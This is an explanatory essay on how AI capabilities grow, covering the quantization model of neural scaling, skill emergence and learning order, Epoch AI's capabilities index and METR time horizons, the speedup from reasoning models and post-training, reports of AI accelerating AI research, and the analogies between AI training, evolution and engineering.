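Real jumps in single skills are compatible with a smooth loss curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derived one from the other. They assumed that knowledge comes in separate skills, that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that models learn the most frequently used skills first. They also assumed that the k-th most used skill matters for a share of tokens equal to

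p(k) = k^−(a+1) / Z

where a is a positive constant and Z makes the shares add up to one.

In the simplest case, each token depends on a single skill, and learning the skill removes a fixed amount H of reducible loss from those tokens. After a model has learned n skills, the loss that remains comes from all the skills it hasn't learned:

remaining loss = H × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

For large n, the sum of k^−(a+1) over all the later skills is close to the area under the curve x^−(a+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−a / a. Therefore

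remaining loss ≈ (H / aZ) × n^−a

If a is 1, for example, the frequencies fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and 5.8% of the original reducible loss remains after 10 skills and 0.6% after 100. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, N, and the loss falls as N^−a, which is the form of the size term in the Chinchilla formula.

The formula also shows why the jumps are hard to see on a loss chart. Learning the n-th skill removes about a/n of the remaining loss. Michaud and colleagues measured a at about 0.083 for the Pythia models, so learning the thousandth skill would remove less than 0.01% of the remaining loss.

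The team tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles. To solve each puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 added up to an odd or even number. The puzzles' frequencies followed the formula with a = 0.4. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped at a different time, with the networks learning the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. The average loss over all 500 followed a smooth power law.

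The evidence from real language models is weaker. To estimate how often models use each skill, the team grouped tokens that pushed the weights of the smallest Pythia model in similar directions. The group sizes fell with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08, and the team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The loss on most tokens also fell at several model sizes instead of one. The team suggests that most tokens draw on many skills, but concedes that a process that is smooth at every level might be a simpler explanation.

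Training length poses another difficulty. If rarer skills take proportionally longer to learn, the loss should fall as a power of the number of training steps, with exponent a/(a+1), where a is the exponent for model size. Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla formula has a size exponent of 0.348, which would imply an exponent of 0.258 for the amount of training text, but the fitted value was 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model in which a network learns skills one after another. This model predicts equal exponents for size and training steps, which is closer to the fit, although the paper doesn't claim that the model fully describes how loss scales.

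### Where the averaging fails

The overall loss curve looks smooth if a model learns many small skills at different times. A skill that unlocked many others would make the curve less smooth, since the model would get better at predicting many tokens at once. Induction heads are the clearest case. When they formed, they made a visible bump in the overall loss, and in the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, this was the only place where the curve got steeper.

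Skills depend on one another. In an artificial task in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), a network sometimes had to train on broad data to learn one narrow skill, because the broad data taught it the prerequisites. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 combined tasks, such as putting a verb in its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it, with the simple tasks they were built from. In 54 cases the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts, in 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. This suggests that a part can help without being necessary, at least as these tests measure it.

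A smooth loss curve is only weak evidence that no such unlocking has happened. In the quantization model with a = 0.083, a network that went from 1,000 skills to 1,100 all at once would cut its remaining loss by only 0.8%. Induction heads were visible in the loss curve because they help with almost any text that repeats itself. In large models they form in the first 1% or 2% of training, so every new generation acquires them early and they can't explain the gains from one generation to the next.

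The averaging also fails when the test that matters depends on a single skill. Zhao and colleagues showed this with MMLU, a test in which a model must pick one of four answers in a set format. They took a Qwen model with half a billion weights, reset parts of its last layers at random, and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored near zero, far below the 25% they would get by guessing, because they hadn't learned to answer in the right format. At 10%, some models still scored near zero and the others scored 25% or more. When MMLU made up more than 20%, all of them scored about 25% or better.

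A model three times as large reached that level consistently with only 10% of its data from MMLU. Resetting layers is an artificial way to imitate separate training runs, but the model clearly needed the format skill for any of its knowledge to show in its score. The same could happen with a dangerous ability if a model has every component but one. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that scaling laws fitted to small models are of limited use for predicting when a larger one will become hazardous.

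### What gradient descent decides

Liu and colleagues also tested whether different models learn skills in the same order. They tracked 91 simple and combined tasks during the training of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. For each pair of models, they compared the order in which the models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. Two models trained on very different data, one mostly natural language and the other heavy on code, had a correlation of 0.87. The models learned copying first, then simple text operations, and multistep arithmetic late.

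None of the developers wrote down that order. But they all used transformers, next-token prediction and large amounts of ordinary text, so the agreement may come partly from those shared choices. The correlations also dropped substantially when the researchers measured each task against a model's own best score instead of a fixed score.

Recipes have more influence over timing. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model of 254 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before 100 billion tokens of web text. It reached 80% average accuracy on 17 language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model that skipped the logic. By the end of training it scored 87.4% and the other model scored 77.3%, although its loss was only about 0.4% lower. A warm-up on sorting and set operations lowered the loss almost as much, but the final score of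 76.8% was no better than without a warm-up. The size of the gain is a little uncertain because the team counted only tasks that at least one of the models with a warm-up had mastered.

Ordinary training settings also affect when skills appear. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), when induction heads form depends on the batch size but not on the size of the model. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a simplified transformer the time needed grows with the square of the passage length, so doubling the length would quadruple the time. Larger models learned sooner in the Pythia experiments, but those tested whole tasks that required several heads at once, which may explain the different result for size.

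Gradient descent determines the internal method a model learns, as it did with the clock arithmetic, and on ordinary text it also determines much of the order in which skills appear. People's choices influence when skills appear, and in the reinforcement-learning puzzles they determined whether the skill appeared at all.

These effects probably mostly cancel out in broad measures of progress. Suppose each of 100 skills has an even chance of appearing in a model of a given size, independently of the others. Two runs of the same recipe could differ completely on any one skill, but the total number of skills would usually fall between 40 and 60. As models grow and the chances improve, the total rises steadily even though each skill arrives abruptly. The inner loop could still change the trend if a skill that appeared late in training made many others appear at once. In these studies, the only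 skills that had such a broad effect appeared near the start of training.

That evidence comes from models with at most 13 billion weights, and the experiments that repeated training from many random starts used much smaller ones. Zhao and colleagues note that repeating training many times would be too expensive for large models. A developer who trains one flagship model per generation therefore can't easily tell whether a missing skill comes from the recipe or from an unlucky random start.

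## Explaining changes in the pace of progress between model generations

Frontier training runs are too expensive to repeat, so most evidence about progress at full size comes from the models that companies release. Two releases usually differ in many ways at once, but in a few pairs either the recipe or the amount of training is nearly the same. Comparing the models in these pairs requires a measure that stays useful for several years, and few AI tests do.

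### Two long-running measures

Most benchmarks last one to three years before the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI gets around this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which joins many benchmarks into a single scale. Models that took several of the tests link the older, easier ones to the newer, harder ones. For a similar index built from mathematics tests, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this formula:

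chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, a model one unit stronger is right 73% of the time, and a model two units stronger is right 88% of the time. A program finds the values that best fit all the results. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The spacing between scores depends on this formula, so going from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as going from 160 to 170.

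METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. Models then attempt each task six times. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

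According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do anything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times also lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project, so they take longer.

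### How firm the change of slope is

The ECI shows a clear change around September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models of the older kind and another to the record-setting reasoning models:

| | Older kind | Reasoning models |
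|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models in the fit | 10, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 13, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 |
| Slope, points per year | 6 | 14 |
| Height of the line on September 12, 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 |

The second line starts 4.7 points above the first, about nine months of progress at the old pace, and then rises more than twice as fast.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well this description holds up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of ability, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, and repeated this as it added each new model. On three measures (the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index), a pair of lines, one for each kind of model, predicted best. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the evidence that progress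 sped up is stronger than the evidence that it sped up at a single moment.

The individual ECI scores also make the date of the speedup uncertain. In the first year, the record rose only from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next twelve months, non-reasoning models gained 11 points, ending with GPT-4.5. The slope of 6 points a year averages a flat year with a fast one, so some of the speedup may have begun before the first reasoning models. GPT-4's score is also uncertain by several points, so the first year may have been flatter or steeper than it looks.

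METR's time horizons also point to a speedup. METR originally estimated that they doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The shorter doubling time raises the implied growth from 10-fold to 17-fold a year, so the estimated rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

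*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

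*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models had passed this easier range by April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 reached 1 hour 32 minutes. Passing through it could explain some of the earlier speedup, but not the fast growth since.

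By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer. The ECI covers 2026 more continuously. Its record stayed at Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June to at least the end of August, while the trend line rose to 165. Then GPT-6 Astra scored 169, which the trend line does not reach until December, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174.

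Epoch AI's trend line predicted a score of about 168 for that date, and Fable 5.2 scored at the upper end of the 90% interval, about 174. About one record in twenty would score that high by chance even if the trend had not changed, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the score "just one data point". Epoch AI had also just changed its scoring method, but the change moved scores by only about one point on average.

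### GPT-4.5 and the effect of more compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Epoch AI counts it as the last record-setting model of the older kind. It is the best available test of using much more compute with a familiar kind of recipe. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5. It has historically used about 100 times as much for each whole-number generation of GPT as for the one before, so a guess based on the name is that GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

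GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, about 8 points above the most recent version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, and 11 above the original GPT-4. The trend line for older models predicted 135.6 for its release date, so GPT-4.5 was about 2 points above the trend, well inside the prediction interval. Using much more compute with the older kind of recipe produced a real improvement that roughly continued the existing trend, with no sign of a leap.

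However, the recipe wasn't held fixed. OpenAI presumably changed its data and architecture in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Some of the 11 points must come from those changes, which would make the effect of compute smaller than it looks.

DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model, shows how much a recipe can matter at this level. A version released a month after GPT-4.5 scored 137.1. The first version had scored 133.1 in December, so about 4 points came from later work, probably in post-training. Pretraining the first version took about as many operations as pretraining Kimi K2. That many operations would cost between $4 million and $17 million at the rental prices given earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses an illustrative pretraining cost of $200 million for GPT-4.5.

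### Four OpenAI models on one base

The opposite comparison keeps the pretrained model the same and varies the post-training. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o. They say that post-training, particularly more reinforcement learning, drove all of OpenAI's gains for 18 months.

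| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

If the report is right, one base model gained 21 points in 15 months, or about 17 a year, nearly three times the rate for the older kind of model. GPT-4o serves as a control because OpenAI updated it in August and November 2024 without turning it into a reasoning model, and its score rose by only half a point.

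The claim about the shared base is plausible but unconfirmed. Kourabi and Patel don't name a source, and OpenAI hasn't published the details. The claim is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier argument that OpenAI chose to do more post-training on a model smaller than GPT-4.5. But Kourabi and Patel also describe OpenAI feeding data from its various projects back into midtraining. If it did that for these models, the weights that entered post-training differed slightly each time, and "post-training alone" is too strong.

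Reasoning models also spend far more computation on each answer, so part of the gain came from computation done after training. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of one another, and its indices can't separate their effects.

DeepSeek provides a better-documented case because it published how it built its reasoning model R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 the following month. The 90% intervals of the two scores don't overlap. The 6.6-point gain equals about a year of progress at the old pace, and DeepSeek achieved it without pretraining a new model.

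The step from o1 to o3 comes closest to scaling up the inner loop within one kind of recipe, because OpenAI used over ten times as much compute for o3. The score rose 4.4 points in four months, or about 13 points a year. That is slightly below the average trend for reasoning models, so the extra compute did not produce a jump above the trend. The next step was similar on METR's first set of tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares the horizons of o3, at 1 hour 32 minutes, and GPT-5, at 2 hours 17 minutes. At that rate, the horizon would double in about 197 days, close to the old seven-month pace.

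Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought a much bigger jump possible, given reasonable arguments that greatly enlarged reinforcement learning would bring the horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. It had reached a little over two hours by then. Greenblatt concluded that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than historically, and that neither the increase in reinforcement learning nor several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced very large jumps.

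### Equal compute, five years apart

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights anyone can download. According to Epoch AI, it used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3, which was trained in 2020. It scores far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Since the two models used the same amount of compute, the difference must come from the training recipe, including the data.

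Epoch AI used the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's older, non-reasoning models to calculate a compute-equivalent gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Over five years, that compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold.

The range is wide because the comparison depends on one test and one pair of models. Training text that resembles MMLU questions could also inflate the gain. On the ECI, gpt-oss-20b scored 136.8, ten points above the first GPT-4, but its 90% interval is 127.5 to 139.4.

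The compute might not be equal either, because a large model can write training text for a small one, and it is unclear whether the large model's compute should then count toward the small one's total. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained to imitate a large one. It kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the compute, but it couldn't have existed without BERT. If a bigger OpenAI model helped to train gpt-oss-20b, then some of the apparent recipe gain comes from that model's compute.

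### Reasoning models as a change of recipe

The shift to reasoning models came from changes developers made to the training recipe. They chose problems whose answers a program can check, starting with mathematics, and later built practice environments for coding and office software. They also wrote the rule that turns a checked answer into a reward and decided how much compute to spend on this training. Gradient descent then adjusted the model to increase its reward. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so developers don't specify which intermediate steps the model should write.

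Timing is harder to explain, because reinforcement learning is much older than language models. Part of the answer lies in how often the base model succeeds by luck. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt and gets k attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model gets 64 attempts at each problem. If p is 1 in 10,000, only 0.6% of the problems produce any success. On the rest, every attempt scores zero, so the update can't favor any of them. If p is 1 in 100, 47% of the problems produce a success. A better base model that raises p by this much therefore makes over 70 times as many problems useful for training. As described in the previous section, a 4-billion-weight model made no progress on programming puzzles that it never solved, until researchers gave it partial credit.

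On this account, pretraining improved gradually for years until an old technique suddenly became effective. The threshold depended on training recipes as well as size. gpt-oss-20b used no more compute than GPT-3, but five years of better recipes evidently made it a good enough base for reasoning. The mathematics is convincing, but nobody has published a test of the argument across a full range of frontier-sized base models.

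A single new idea would normally produce a one-time gain in capability. The new post-training methods sped up progress because they let developers add compute to a stage they had neglected. According to Epoch AI, most developers before September 2024 spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustrative budget of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining costs an extra $400 million.

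Post-training can't keep producing gains for so little compute. By one estimate, developers are multiplying post-training compute by ten every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining after eight months, and each further tripling would at least double total compute. In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they could sustain the pace for only one to two years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). The online post *METR Time Horizons* likewise predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute.

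As of November 2026, the slowdown hadn't shown up in the ECI. OpenAI may have found another source of growth in time, since Kourabi and Patel reported in January that it had fixed its pretraining problems and could scale up both stages. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI also explains why OpenAI didn't apply the new post-training to GPT-4.5, its largest model. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments, and each takes longer on a bigger model because the model has to work through the practice tasks. OpenAI also lacked enough good training tasks and was under pressure from competitors. So it trained a smaller model further, and GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 while scoring 12 points higher.

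### What developers say about 2026

Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy sets two conditions. Overall abilities must be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the plausible cause must be AI automating that research rather than more compute or other inputs.

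Anthropic has mixed incentives for making such a claim. Fast progress appeals to investors, but the threshold is part of a safety policy, and a company can face legal trouble for misstatements in a securities filing. An outside check is therefore worth more than Anthropic's statement, and METR carried one out with unusual access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing research probably explains most of the acceleration.

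Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that last point. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both organizations remain quite uncertain about it.

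The public ECI scores roughly support the doubling. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, a rate of 13 points a year. It then reached 174 by November 2026, a rate of 24 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. Measuring only to Claude Fable 5 in June gives 22 points a year, so the result doesn't depend on the latest record alone. But Anthropic was 3 points behind GPT-5 in September 2025, and some of its gain since then was catching up.

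Todd raised the same possibility about Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model that was well ahead of the trend on long coding tasks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives two other possible explanations, a fluke and an unusually large increase in training compute. A jump in compute would bring future progress forward without raising the long-run rate.

To double the overall pace of progress, research would have to more than double its speed, because compute supplies part of the growth. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that better chips add a factor of about 1.5 a year, greater investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3, for a total of 11.25. Doubling the pace on a logarithmic scale would raise the annual total to 11.25², or about 127. If chips and investment still supplied a factor of 3.75,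 better algorithms would have to add a factor of about 34 a year instead of 3, which is 3.2 times as fast on the same scale.

Cotra, using somewhat different assumptions, estimates 2.5 to 3 times. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so if labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to grow by the square of that factor. Cotra estimates that it must grow 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 once the easiest ideas are used up. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models speed them up about 12 times. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it appears, since people judge their own productivity poorly and the squaring depends entirely on the assumption of equal importance.

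*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes part of the recent speedup to progress getting easier, with reinforcement learning as the main example, rather than to more research effort. An easy new source of gains eventually runs out, whereas researchers who work faster can keep accelerating progress as their tools improve.

If Anthropic's explanation is right, trained models are now helping to write and test the next training recipe. The change in pace would then come from the search for recipes, even though gradient descent produced the models that help with it.

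For OpenAI and Google, much of the detail comes from outside analysts. Kourabi and Patel think Google spent under 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that Google, Anthropic and xAI all gained significantly from bigger pretraining runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro still set an ECI record in March 2025, two points above o1. It seems that two companies with very different budgets for reinforcement learning ended up near the same trend line, so no single ingredient can explain its slope.

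### Compute, data and benchmark targeting as rival explanations

**Compute growth** explains much of the long-run pace of progress. In the DeepMind split, chips and investment together account for about 55% of yearly growth on a logarithmic scale. Compute growth poorly explains why abilities improved faster in 2024, because training compute and new computing capacity were both growing more slowly than before. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. The quantity of new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

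Compute still matters in ways these figures don't measure. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, with most of it going to the experiments developers use to find recipes. GPT-5 may have cost less than GPT-4.5 in its final training run but more in total.

**Spending on data** fits the change in pace better. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning, and that AI abilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Epoch thinks better data explains this more easily than recipes that help only at larger scale. Kourabi and Patel believe that purchased practice tasks played a huge part in Kimi K2 Thinking. This reasoning version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 5.5 points higher than the original, four months later.

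But spending doesn't show how much the data improved the models, and nobody outside the companies can see what each purchase returned. Data and reinforcement learning are also hard to separate as causes, because reinforcement learning raised the value of tasks with checkable answers, which led the companies to buy so many of them. Better data would keep progress fast for as long as developers can find or build new tasks, but it would not by itself explain why progress sped up when it did.

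Benchmark targeting could make progress look faster than it is. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their efforts and a program can check the answer. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, models get five attempts to submit working code for an unusual problem, with no outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best, which means they showed no sign of acceleration. The acceleration on the other measures may therefore partly reflect targeting, although only about a year of WeirdML data comes from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a change. The agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons is also weaker evidence than it seems, since both favor the kinds of task that developers train on.

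METR's November 2026 update moved further from checkable tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that horizons on checkable tasks kept growing exponentially. A curve built only from open-ended tasks would probably be lower than the ECI or METR's curve, and it might not bend in 2024.

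## Comparing AI training with evolution and with engineering

Benchmark records cover only a few years, and none includes a takeoff, so people who forecast one often reason by analogy. One common analogy compares gradient descent to natural selection, which improved animals blindly for hundreds of millions of years and then produced humans, whose abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards. Another compares AI development to ordinary engineering, such as aircraft design, in which people test and improve their own designs. Much of the disagreement is about whether evolution corresponds to the inner loop, in which gradient descent adjusts the weights, or to the outer loop, in which developers revise the training recipe.

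### The genome as code

Byrnes wrote *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* in 2021. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The evolution analogy, as Byrnes defines it, combines three claims:

- People write an automatic search, such as gradient descent, and the search finds the model, as evolution found the human brain.
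- The search does most of the design work. The model might run its own reinforcement learning internally, for example, without anyone knowing.
- The finished model is an AGI without further help from the search. People don't have to wait for descendants with better genes before they can answer a hard question.

Byrnes expects at most two of these to be true of the first AGI. People might design the learning algorithm themselves and leave only a few settings to a search. Or the search might keep running while the AI is in use, so that the AI learns as a person does throughout life. Byrnes finds the second possibility quite likely and prefers a different analogy for it:

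| Humans | AI |
|---|---|
| Genome | Code for training and running the model |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

Gradient descent corresponds to a person's learning from birth onward. The outer loop corresponds to evolution, except that the engineers who write the code run it, which is why this table has no row for evolution.

The relative sizes roughly fit the analogy between the genome and AI code. A human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has over 100 trillion connections, so Byrnes infers that people learn almost all of their knowledge after birth. Byrnes later conceded that the number of connections is a poor measure of stored information, but thinks the inference still holds. In AI, the code is likewise tiny compared with the weights.

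### Why Byrnes expects people to design the learner

Part of the case for comparing AI training with engineering is historical. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds and tested their designs, and nobody built an aircraft by evolving thousands of random ones. People also invented all the well-known learning algorithms. Byrnes thinks this is because automatic search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles, so they suit human designers.

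A search that designs a learner from scratch would also be slow, because each candidate has to learn for long enough to show what it can do. Byrnes guesses that an early AGI would need at least weeks or months to build up common sense. If each trial took a month and the trials ran one at a time, a decade would allow only 120 of them. Byrnes estimates that such a search would gain only dozens of bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Rather than wait for the search, programmers would inspect each result, guess what went wrong and run small tests, as developers do in the outer loop.

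Byrnes also expects a learner that emerges inside a neural network to run slowly. Networks mostly multiply matrices, so a learner that needed to sort a list would have to build a clumsy sorting method out of matrix multiplications, while a programmer could use the chip's built-in operations. Byrnes thinks the slowdown could be many orders of magnitude. One commenter expected it to be well under tenfold, because developers can pick a network design that suits the chips, but neither measured the slowdown.

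### How many bits a search supplies

Another commenter objected that researchers had already automated the design of learning algorithms, and asked why a 2021 evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues didn't count as an example. That search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning that improves each prediction by comparing it with the next one.

Byrnes replied that the search had chosen only the loss function. The rest was probably thousands of lines of code that people had written using their knowledge of reinforcement learning. By Byrnes's calculation, the loss function contained at most 104 bits of information. That still allows 2¹⁰⁴ possibilities, or about 2 × 10³¹. But the researchers had designed the search space to include the existing algorithms, and they could read the winning formula and explain why it worked. The K2 flagship's weights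 take up about 6 trillion bits, and nobody can read them and explain why they work in the same way.

A few bits of information can still matter a great deal, such as those that distinguish a good learning rate from a disastrous one. Byrnes accepts this and allows that a few more such searches might even be enough to reach AGI. He claims only that they supply too little information to create a learner whose workings nobody understands.

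That argument works against evolving a learner from scratch, but it doesn't rule out one that forms inside a network during ordinary training, because gradient descent supplies far more information than a search over recipes. Several commenters pointed to GPT-3, which could learn a new task from a few examples in its input while its weights stayed fixed. Byrnes answered that GPT-3 couldn't keep extending its knowledge this way, if only because its input had a maximum length. Byrnes also doubted that training could produce a model that starts out knowing a lot and also learns well, since a model that already knows the answers has less need to learn.

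The second doubt looks weaker now. Models in 2026 complete software tasks that take people many hours, and they work out much of the solution without any change to their weights. But they begin the next task with the same weights, so Byrnes's distinction between using a model and permanently improving it still holds.

### Pope's arithmetic

Some people argue that AI will repeat the human jump, which they call the "sharp left turn". Pope agrees that humans made such a jump but attributes it to a peculiarity of evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and their offspring start again with the genes they inherit. Human culture let some of the learning survive.

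If a brain makes two learning updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while natural selection makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture still gets about 120,000 updates per generation. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

The inputs are guesses, and the calculation treats an update in a brain as equal to an update in the gene pool. Pope thinks brain updates probably accumulate information better, which would widen the gap. Even if the answer is a hundred times too high, culture would still be a thousand times faster than evolution, so the explanation doesn't depend on precise numbers.

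To reproduce this jump, an AI developer would have to give billions of times more resources to individual learners than to the process that designs them, and then delete the learners. Pope thinks nobody would do this because it is a terrible way to build a capable system. Researchers have tried milder versions, such as Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which trains a network's starting weights so that the network can learn a new task in a few steps. It used 10 to 40 times more compute on learning the individual tasks than on updating the starting weights. Later researchers removed nearly all of the task-specific learning and got about the same performance.

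Developers start each new model from fresh weights, much as animals are born without what their parents learned. Recovering everything earlier models learned would add little, because each generation uses much more compute than the one before. If the increase is tenfold, all the earlier generations together used only about 11% as much compute as the newest one.

### Does the spending on experiments change the answer?

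Pope also doubted that OpenAI used as much compute in total to tune GPT-4 as it did for the final training run. Later evidence suggests that this pattern probably doesn't hold for AI companies in general. The three companies that Denain and Wu studied spent between 3.4 and 9.4 times as much on other research and development computing as on final runs.

That doesn't directly refute Pope, since the figures cover periods after GPT-4 and include much besides tuning. For OpenAI in 2024, tuning would have cost more than the final runs if it made up over about 11% of the other spending. If the other work used chips half as efficiently as the final runs, tuning would have needed about 21% of that spending to exceed them in operations. Both thresholds are low. Epoch AI also excludes "derisking runs", the trial runs that prepare for a final one, from its cost for final runs, and Pope would class them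 as tuning. So his claim was probably wrong for OpenAI by 2024, though it may have been right for GPT-4.

The correction weakens one of Pope's premises. Developers throw away the weights of most test models, so they do discard a lot of learning, somewhat as evolution did. But the tests were meant to show which recipes work, and developers keep that knowledge and use it in the next model.

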